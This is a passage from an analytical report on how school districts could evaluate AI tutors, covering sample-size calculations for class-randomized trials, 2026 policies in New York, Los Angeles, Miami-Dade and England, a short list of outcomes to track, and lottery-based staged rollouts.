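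The bracket is the variance of one class's average when the outcome's variance is set to 1. It adds ρ, the variance from what pupils in a class have in common, to (1 − ρ)/m, the variance from which pupils happen to be in the class. The trial compares two groups of J/2 classes. Each group's average has a variance of 2/J times the bracket, so the difference between the two averages has a variance of 4/J times the bracket.

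Suppose researchers can recruit 1,000 pupils. If they assign each one singly, every pupil counts as a class of one. The first part is then 1, and the smallest detectable effect is 2.8 × √(4/1,000), or about 0.18 SD. If the same pupils are in 40 classes of 25 and ρ is 0.10, the calculation runs as follows:

1. 0.10 + 0.90/25 = 0.136
2. 0.136 × 4/40 = 0.0136
3. 2.8 × √0.0136 = 0.33 SD

The 1,000 pupils give about as much information as 294 pupils assigned individually. The table shows how the result changes with the number of classes, the number of pupils measured in each, and ρ.

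| Classes | Pupils measured per class | ρ | Smallest detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 pupils assigned singly | – | – | 0.18 SD |
| 40 | 25 | 0.10 | 0.33 SD |
| 40 | 25 | 0.30 | 0.51 SD |
| 200 | 25 | 0.10 | 0.15 SD |
| 200 | 7 | 0.10 | 0.19 SD |
| 200 | 25 | 0.30 | 0.23 SD |

Measuring more pupils per class doesn't help much. With 40 classes and ρ at 0.10, the smallest detectable effect would stay above 0.28 SD however many pupils were measured in each class. Researchers can save a lot by measuring only a few pupils in each of many classes. Boon-Falleur and colleagues picked seven at random from each class. With seven pupils in each of 200 classes (1,400 in total), researchers can detect almost as small an effect as with 1,000 pupils assigned individually.

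The right value of ρ depends on the outcome. *Patterns of intra-cluster correlation coefficients in school-based cluster randomised controlled trials*, by Parker, Nunns and colleagues, estimates it for pupils' social and emotional outcomes using data from five British trials. Dong, Reinke and colleagues (2016) did the same for younger American children with data from four large trials. In the study by Downey and colleagues, about 8% of the variation in teachers' ratings lay between schools, so 0.10 is a plausible guess for ratings of that kind. For a norm, ρ should be higher, because agreement among classmates is part of what makes it a norm. If classmates agreed completely, measuring more than one pupil per class would add no information.

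Mulolli and colleagues found that, for test scores in four US states, differences between teachers within a school are, with few exceptions, larger than differences between schools. Randomizing classes within schools removes the differences between schools but leaves the larger differences between teachers.

Researchers can detect smaller effects by also measuring the outcome before the trial. Khanmigo's effect of 0.06 SD was detectable with only 53 clusters largely because earlier maths scores predict later ones closely. The measures in the French study correlated at only about 0.5 from one year to the next, so an earlier measure would explain about a quarter of the variation in a later one. If that held for classes as well as pupils, a trial with 200 classes of 25 could detect an effect of 0.13 SD instead of 0.15.

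Even this is too coarse for some decisions. In the earlier two-skill example, a fall of 0.067 SD in persistence was enough to turn a useful AI tutor into a harmful one. Detecting a fall of that size would take about 950 classes of 25, or about 710 with a baseline measure of persistence. Detecting the 0.11 SD loss of motivation in Türkiye would take about 350 classes without a baseline measure. A finding of "no significant effect" on persistence in a smaller trial is therefore weak evidence that the tutor is safe.

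A trial that measures norms has to be long as well as large, because norms probably change slowly, and the software changes in the meantime. Harrison and colleagues call AI tutoring a "moving intervention" for this reason and propose many short trials that researchers can repeat and combine. Short trials are a good way to keep test results up to date, but they suit norms less well, because a class may need a year rather than four weeks to settle into new habits.

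### Hard, costly and impossible

Persistence, interest and cooperation are hard to measure because every instrument mixes them with something else. A pupil can solve many subtraction problems because she is diligent or because she is quick. Using several instruments helps if they have different faults. If self-ratings fall while attendance, task scores and teacher ratings all improve, pupils are probably judging themselves by higher standards, which is called reference bias. If all four measures fall, reference bias can hardly be the reason.

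The main obstacle to measuring changes in norms is cost. Researchers know how to ask pupils what their classmates expect, and observers can count how often a class laughs at a wrong answer. A trial also needs hundreds of classes, and schools that will accept random assignment of the tutor.

Other questions would remain even with better instruments. Duckworth and Yeager ask whether a child who leaves the toys alone when an adult tells her to is controlling herself or just obeying. Researchers could partly answer this by seeing whether she still leaves them alone after the adult has left the room. But they couldn't use such a test to decide whether the school should teach obedience.

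Suppose a very large trial showed that pupils with an AI tutor ask their teacher fewer questions and try for longer on their own. Some of the working-class parents in Calarco's study would probably see this as progress, and some of the middle-class parents would probably see it as a loss. The trial could measure how much the pupils' behaviour changed, but not whether the change was good.

A follow-up might show which habit leads to higher earnings, which would be useful and might persuade some parents. But a norm can raise earnings and still be bad. Bowles and Gintis believed that employers rewarded the obedience schools taught, and they objected to it for that reason.

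## What should schools track before adopting AI tutors at scale?

Most school systems can't run a trial with hundreds of classes before they decide about AI tutors, and several large ones have already decided. Some have banned the tools for most pupils, one has given a chatbot to all its high schools, and England is paying companies to build tutors. Banning the tools for everyone or buying them for everyone leaves a district without similar pupils to compare.

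### Decisions in late 2026

In September 2026, New York City banned generative AI, including AI tutors, for pupils from its programme for two-year-olds up to eighth grade. The moratorium lasts for the 2026–27 school year and affects nearly 600,000 pupils, two thirds of the system, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). Pupils with disabilities and multilingual learners can still use the tools they need.

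Mayor Zohran Mamdani argued in the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference* (2026) that children need to develop skills alongside their peers, and said he had yet to see a study showing a benefit in elementary or middle school that the companies hadn't sponsored. The first reason is close to what Durkheim and Dreeben thought a school class was for. The second is fair for elementary schools, but for middle schools it is harder to reconcile with the Khanmigo trial, which found a small gain, although practice without the chat could explain that gain.

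New York City high schools may apply to pilot one of five AI tools, with a limit of 50,000 pupils. *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* describes a "limited evaluation plan" that the school system is still developing. The system's standard software review covers privacy and security but not yet whether pupils learn from a tool. One of the tools, Edia, coaches pupils through maths problems for up to 20 minutes a week, or about 12 hours over a 36-week year. Pupils using Khanmigo practised for about as long in their second year and gained 0.08 standard deviations, so New York may have to detect an effect that small.

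Los Angeles went further within hours. The district blocked generative AI on school laptops and tablets for an estimated 378,000 pupils, according to *LAUSD students barred from AI use* (Dale, 2026). Until then, pupils aged 13 and over could use it under supervision. *LAUSD restricts all students from using AI tools* (Merod, 2026) reports that the block lasts for the school year while the district reviews its policy. In Chicago, school board candidates were signing a pledge to demand a three-year moratorium, according to Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026).

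In May 2025, Miami-Dade, the third-largest US school district, was introducing Google's Gemini to more than 105,000 high-school pupils, according to WLRN's *How Miami schools are leading 100,000 students into the AI future* (2025). In one lesson, 11th-graders asked Gemini to imitate President Kennedy and then judged the result against his real speeches. This isn't tutoring, and a district that gives pupils a general chatbot will get many such uses at once. Three months later, the school board ordered guidelines on how much AI pupils may use in assignments (WLRN's *AI in schools* (2025)). In February 2026, the district added free SAT practice through Gemini (Miami-Dade County Public Schools, 2026).

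In England, the government wants AI tutors to reach up to 450,000 disadvantaged pupils a year. It offered up to eight companies £300,000 each to develop tools for Years 9 and 10 (ages 13 to 15) in English, maths, science and languages (UK government, *Edtech and AI companies invited to help build safe AI tutoring tools*). The companies include Eedi, Medly AI, and Pearson working with Anthropic (Computer Weekly, *Six companies selected as AI tutoring development partners*). Google also won a contract but has since left, and the consultancy PA Consulting has replaced it (Kenney, 2026, *Google no longer helping government develop AI tutoring tools for schools*).

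The table shows which outcomes each system's organisers have named.

| System | Policy | Outcomes named |
|---|---|---|
| New York City | Moratorium up to grade 8, five pilots in high schools | None yet for the pilots. A coalition of pupils, teachers, parents and others will assess the moratorium and the pilots and report in April 2027 |
| Los Angeles | Block on school devices in every grade | Screen time and app use, from the district's filtering software |
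| Miami-Dade | Gemini for high-school pupils | "Learning outcomes and operational efficiency", as aims |
| England | AI tutors for Years 9 and 10, in schools from 2027 | Learning outcomes, including those of disadvantaged pupils. Companies will also report on the effects on pupils and teachers |

The Miami-Dade entry, from Google's *Partnering to power Miami's AI-ready future*, describes improvements the partners hope for, not a plan to measure them.

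England has the most developed plans. The government's web page *AI Classroom Tutors* promises rigorous trials in schools, partly through a national testing programme. The Education Endowment Foundation, a research charity, will help deliver that programme, according to its *New partnership with the Department for Education*. The government page also describes benchmarks that will check the AI's replies for safety and teaching quality before any trial. But the contract notice from DSIT, the UK's technology department, *AI Tutoring Tools Pioneer Programme*, gives the aim as better "academic attainment", so these trials could easily record the same outcomes as the earlier ones. A two-year trial like the one in Tennessee, started in September 2026, would also finish after the tools had reached schools. DSIT will buy tools for schools under separate contracts, so the government can still write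 broader outcomes into those.

Mamdani wants New York to spend the year studying the technology, but hardly any pupils below ninth grade will be using it. The city can learn from its high schools and from other places, or compare this year with earlier ones, but it can't observe how its own ten-year-olds learn with the technology.

### Existing proposals

In *Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools*, Barnard, Fesler and Loeb propose a way to judge AI tools that doesn't depend on a trial of each one. They draw on five existing frameworks to list 15 competencies that help pupils thrive. Academic knowledge is one, and the others include social skills, self-regulation, autonomy, curiosity, belonging, and coping with anxiety, boredom and frustration in a subject.

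They name five kinds of experience that they think build these 15 competencies: personalized instruction, complex problem-solving, collaborative projects, substantive discussion and lasting relationships with educators. They suggest judging a tool by whether it widens pupils' access to those experiences, rather than measuring all 15 competencies for every product.

This test is useful because a head teacher can apply it in an afternoon, and the answer stays valid when the software changes. Gemini in the Sierra Leone lessons would probably pass, since pupils worked in pairs and then talked as a class. An AI tutor that replaced a weekly debate would widen access to personalized instruction but narrow access to discussion. A district would need outcome data, not just this test, to weigh one against the other. The test also relies on the link between experiences and competencies. Barnard and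 colleagues call that link well established, which seems too strong for norms, since the classic accounts of what pupils learn from school life rest on little direct evidence.

Pupils may also have access to an AI tutor without using it. In the reading trials, every pupil had one, but many never logged on. Barnard and colleagues therefore ask researchers to record how well schools implement a tool. They also ask for tests taken without the AI, longer follow-up, and measures of motivation, critical thinking and self-regulation.

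Accelerate, the nonprofit behind the Goblins study in Arizona, has commissioned evaluations of several tools. Its *Classroom AI Is Finally Being Put to the Test* (2026) describes studies that followed about 21,000 pupils in 14 states during 2025–26. Schools and companies agreed to take part before anyone knew the results, and Accelerate has promised to publish a synopsis of every study, including the disappointing ones. This is a safeguard because companies usually choose which results to advertise. Quill, one of New York's five pilot tools, was used at a participating school in Newark.

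The studies compare pupils who used a tool with similar pupils who didn't. Accelerate designed them to meet the second tier of evidence in US federal education law, one below randomized trials. They therefore share the weakness of the Goblins result, since keener pupils may use a tool more. Accelerate wants to know whether a school that buys a tool will see its pupils learn more. That is a reasonable question for a buyer, but it leaves out what the pupils would otherwise have been doing.

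Eedi's second trial, run with Google DeepMind, compares four conditions over 12 weeks:

- practice questions and recorded videos, the usual material on the platform
- an AI tutor that knows the question and the pupil's likely misconception
- the same AI tutor with extra information about the pupil
- a human tutor without AI

The trial can show whether knowing more about a pupil improves the AI's help, and whether AI drafts add anything to human tutoring. Its standardized maths test is a clear improvement on questions from Eedi's own platform. But a human tutor checks every message in both AI conditions, so the trial, like Eedi's first one, can't show what happens without those checks. The human-only condition would also have been a good place to ask pupils whether they felt known by their tutor or had become more willing to ask for help in class.

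### A short list of outcomes

The table lists six outcomes a district could realistically track. The instruments come from the studies covered so far, and the costs are rough estimates.

| Outcome | Instrument | When | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning without the AI | The district's own test, plus a few hard problems with a record of how long pupils keep trying | Before the start, at the end of the year, and 6 to 12 months after that | Almost nothing for the test, 10 minutes of lesson time for the problems |
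| Attendance and course records | Days absent, suspensions, failed courses | Each term, starting a year before | A few hours of office work |
| Help from people | Pupils report how often they asked a teacher or classmate last week. An observer counts requests in some lessons | Before the start, then at the end of each year | 5 minutes of lesson time, plus the observer |
| Peer ties | Pupils name the classmates they would ask for help | Before the start, then at the end of each year | 10 minutes, and nearly everyone must answer |
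| Motivation | Questions about the subject, identical for pupils with and without the tutor | Before the start, then at the end of each year | 5 minutes |
| Time displaced | The old timetable beside the new one, and the software's record of minutes | Before the start, then each term | An hour or two of a senior teacher's time |

The surveys and the hard problems take about half an hour per round. Two rounds take an hour, or about 0.1% of the 1,000 hours a pupil spends in class each year.

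The list pairs instruments with different faults, such as self-rated motivation and attendance. It leaves out homework marks, which a chatbot can inflate.

The delayed test is on the list because effects measured later have predicted adult outcomes better than immediate ones. Districts are more likely to drop it than any other item, since they will have renewed or cancelled the contract by the time it is due.

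The question about peer ties doesn't ask pupils which classmates they dislike, because a district doesn't need to know that to judge an AI tutor and many parents would object. Harrison and colleagues point out that asking parents for opt-in consent can itself distort a study, because some kinds of families return the form less often.

The time an AI tutor takes from other activities is the easiest item to track and may be the most informative, because it shows whether the tutor replaced worksheets or discussion. The tutor can also replace activities outside lessons. Accelerate reports that a newly arrived pupil in East Palo Alto spent her free time on an AI app for learning English instead of playing games. Accelerate presents this as encouraging, and it may be, but if the games were with other children, she gave up their company and another way of learning English.

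A district should report every outcome separately for pupils who started out behind, because in the Sierra Leone trial strong pupils gained a lot and weak pupils gained almost nothing. Separate reporting reduces precision only slightly in a trial that assigns whole classes. With 200 classes of 25 and the same assumptions as before, the smallest detectable effect is 0.15 SD for all pupils and about 0.17 SD for the 12 weakest in each class.

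### What a school can see for itself

A single school can find out without a trial how many minutes pupils used the tutor, what they stopped doing to make room for it, and whether the weakest pupils ever logged on. A head teacher can act on this information within a term. In the after-school reading programme, a weekly list of pupils who hadn't logged on would have revealed the main problem by October.

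A school can also notice a large, sudden change. If a class goes from asking its teacher 40 questions a week to asking ten, the teacher can find out why by talking to the pupils.

To tell whether an AI tutor caused a small change, a school needs to compare its pupils with similar pupils who don't have the tutor, preferably with the tutor assigned at random. Suppose average absence falls from 8 days a year to 7.5 after a school adopts the tutor. A milder flu season or a new attendance officer could have caused the same drop. Motivation, friendships and test scores pose the same problem, because the tutor's plausible effects on them are smaller than the ordinary differences between one year and the next.

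### Randomizing the order of schools

A district that intends to buy an AI tutor for everyone can still run a randomized trial, provided that it doesn't start everywhere at once. Take a district with 60 middle schools:

1. In spring, all 60 schools collect the outcomes on the list.
2. The district draws lots in public. Twenty schools start in the autumn, 20 a year later and 20 a year after that.
3. At the end of the first year, the district compares the first 20 schools with the other 40.
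4. At the end of the second year, it compares schools with two years of use, one year and none.
5. Before each new group starts, the district decides whether to go on, using rules that it wrote down before the draw.

The rules matter because a district that has already paid for training will be tempted to explain away a bad result. One rule might be to stop using the tutor if pupils' scores on the test without AI don't improve and they ask people for help less often. Another might be to continue only in lessons that previously used worksheets.

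Few districts could train all their teachers in one summer, so some schools have to wait. A lottery is a fair way to choose them, and it prevents the most enthusiastic schools from going first, which would make any tool look good. The schools that wait also get the version of the software that is current when they start.

The method has limits. Once the last group starts, nobody is left to compare, so it can't measure effects that take five years to appear. Waiting schools may buy something else in the meantime. And 60 schools are too few to detect a small change in behaviour. Suppose that 8% of the variation in an outcome lies between schools, as with the teacher ratings in the kindergarten study, and that each school measures 100 pupils. The smallest detectable effect after the first year is

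2.8 × √[(0.08 + 0.92/100) × (1/20 + 1/40)] = 0.23 SD

Adjusting for an earlier measure of the same outcome might reduce this to 0.20 SD. To detect the 0.067 SD fall in persistence from the two-skill example, the district would need to pool its data with about eight others of the same size that used the same instruments and calendar. Detecting an effect on maths requires fewer schools.

New York's pilots are already big enough for a better evaluation. If all 50,000 places fill up and the five tools share them equally, each tool will have 400 classes of 25. If twice as many classes applied as there are places and the city chose among them by lottery, it could compare 400 classes using each tool with 400 still waiting. That would let it detect effects as small as 0.07 SD, or about 0.06 SD if it also had a measure from before the pilot. This would cost little more than the pilots, but the city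 says it will review applications case by case, which loses the advantage of a lottery.

Los Angeles's filtering software records how long pupils use each app on every district device, "to the second", according to one official. If the district chose some schools by lottery to restart using AI tutors after its committee's last scheduled meeting in April 2027, it would have the same screen records for pupils with and without a tutor. The Khanmigo trial lacked comparable records for both groups.

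### Is waiting too expensive?

Supporters of AI tutors can reasonably object that caution has drawbacks. Khanmigo costs about $15 per pupil a year, and even a small gain in maths is probably worth much more. The UK government points out that private tutoring can cost families hundreds or thousands of pounds a year, so poorer pupils go without. In the debate *AI Tutors* (Bailey and Warner, 2024), John Bailey argues that AI gives people access to expertise, whereas books and the internet gave them access to information. If he is right, each year of delay leaves some children without expert help that other families can buy.

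An even better argument against a ban is that it could leave pupils using less safe AI tools. In a 2025 survey by the research organisation RAND, which Barnard and colleagues cite, 54% of US middle- and high-school pupils said they used AI for school. Los Angeles officials told Dale that they have no way to stop pupils from using it for schoolwork on their own devices. Pupils without a school tutor may therefore be using an open chatbot at home, the kind that lowered exam scores in Türkiye, and a well-designed school tutor could be safer for them.

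A district's decision to wait depends on how sure it is that the tutor helps. Suppose the tutor either raises pupils' overall prospects by 0.06 SD a year or, once everything that tests miss is counted, lowers them by 0.10 SD. The district has 60 schools and a five-year contract. If it starts everywhere, it will never find out which is true, but if it starts in 20 schools, it will know after a year and can then extend the tutor to all 60 or drop it.

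If the district is 70% sure that the tutor helps, each school gains 0.7 × 0.06 − 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.012 SD a year on average. The totals below add up the gains over all schools and years.

| Chance that the tutor helps | Start everywhere | Start in 20 schools |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 60 × 5 × 0.012 = 3.6 | 20 × 0.012 + 0.7 × (60 × 4 × 0.06) = 10.3 |
| 95% | 60 × 5 × 0.052 = 15.6 | 20 × 0.052 + 0.95 × (60 × 4 × 0.06) = 14.7 |

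With these numbers, starting in 20 schools is better unless the district is more than about 92% sure. If the possible harm were only 0.03 SD, the threshold would fall to about 78%. The example makes the staged option look better than it is, because a real trial wouldn't give a certain answer after a year. But it shows that the two sides disagree about how much harm an AI tutor could do. Starting everywhere makes sense if the tutor can't do much harm, but it's better to find out first if the harm could exceed the test gain.

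Chantler-Hicks (2026), in *DfE’s AI tutoring plan prompt calls for more research*, reports that experts consider the evidence on AI tutoring "in its infancy". The evidence doesn't justify 92% confidence in any particular tutor. It doesn't justify a ban in every school either, since a ban prevents the district from learning anything about how well AI tutors work.

Some experts told Education Week (2026) that restrictions can also push companies to remove the most troublesome features from their products. Meg Leta Jones of Georgetown University, interviewed for the same article, thinks there is a good case for switching off such features but prefers that schools or communities decide, especially in big districts. If each school decided for itself, some would have the tools and others would not, so the two groups could be compared, although the comparison would be weaker than one based on a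 lottery.

### Three more objections

An AI tutor will change before the results of a three-year rollout arrive, and Accelerate cites a finding by EdReports that evidence for an established product rarely carries over to its new AI features. Harrison and colleagues argue that the parts of a product change at different speeds. The underlying model may change every few months, but the way the tutor gives feedback changes less often, and the aim of having pupils correct their own mistakes hardly changes at all. They recommend recording the version used in each of their repeated short trials.

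How a school arranges AI tutoring probably affects pupils' habits and relationships more than which version of the tutor it uses. The school decides whether a pupil has a partner, a teacher nearby and a discussion afterwards, and a software update doesn't change that. But if a new version does something of a different kind, such as speaking to a whole group or following a pupil from year to year, this reasoning no longer holds and the district should treat it as a new product.

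Schools mostly don't hold textbooks or ordinary software to this standard, as critics point out, but the 5 percent problem suggests that they should have tested the software more carefully. New York now says it will review all its classroom technology, including evidence of its effect on teaching. Not every tool needs the whole list of checks, and a sensible rule is to match the checking to the time pupils spend on the tool. For a tool that pupils use for 15 minutes a week in place of worksheets, the existing records and a note of what it displaced are enough. A tool that takes several hours a week, or that replaces a teacher or a human tutor, warrants the surveys and the lottery because it changes a child's day far more than a new textbook does.

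The last objection is that schools and companies would game any non-cognitive score that had consequences, as Campbell's law predicts. A district can avoid most of this risk by using such scores only to judge the tool. It should report them for whole groups, never for a named teacher or pupil, and stop collecting them once it has decided whether to adopt the tool.

Companies have an incentive to inflate these measures, because good scores would help them sell. A developer who knew that a district would ask pupils how hard they work could have the tutor constantly praise their effort. England's plan to have suppliers report on their own impact carries this risk. The district or an outside researcher should choose the questions and collect the answers. They should give the most weight to measures the tutor can't easily influence, such as attendance and how often pupils ask a person for help.
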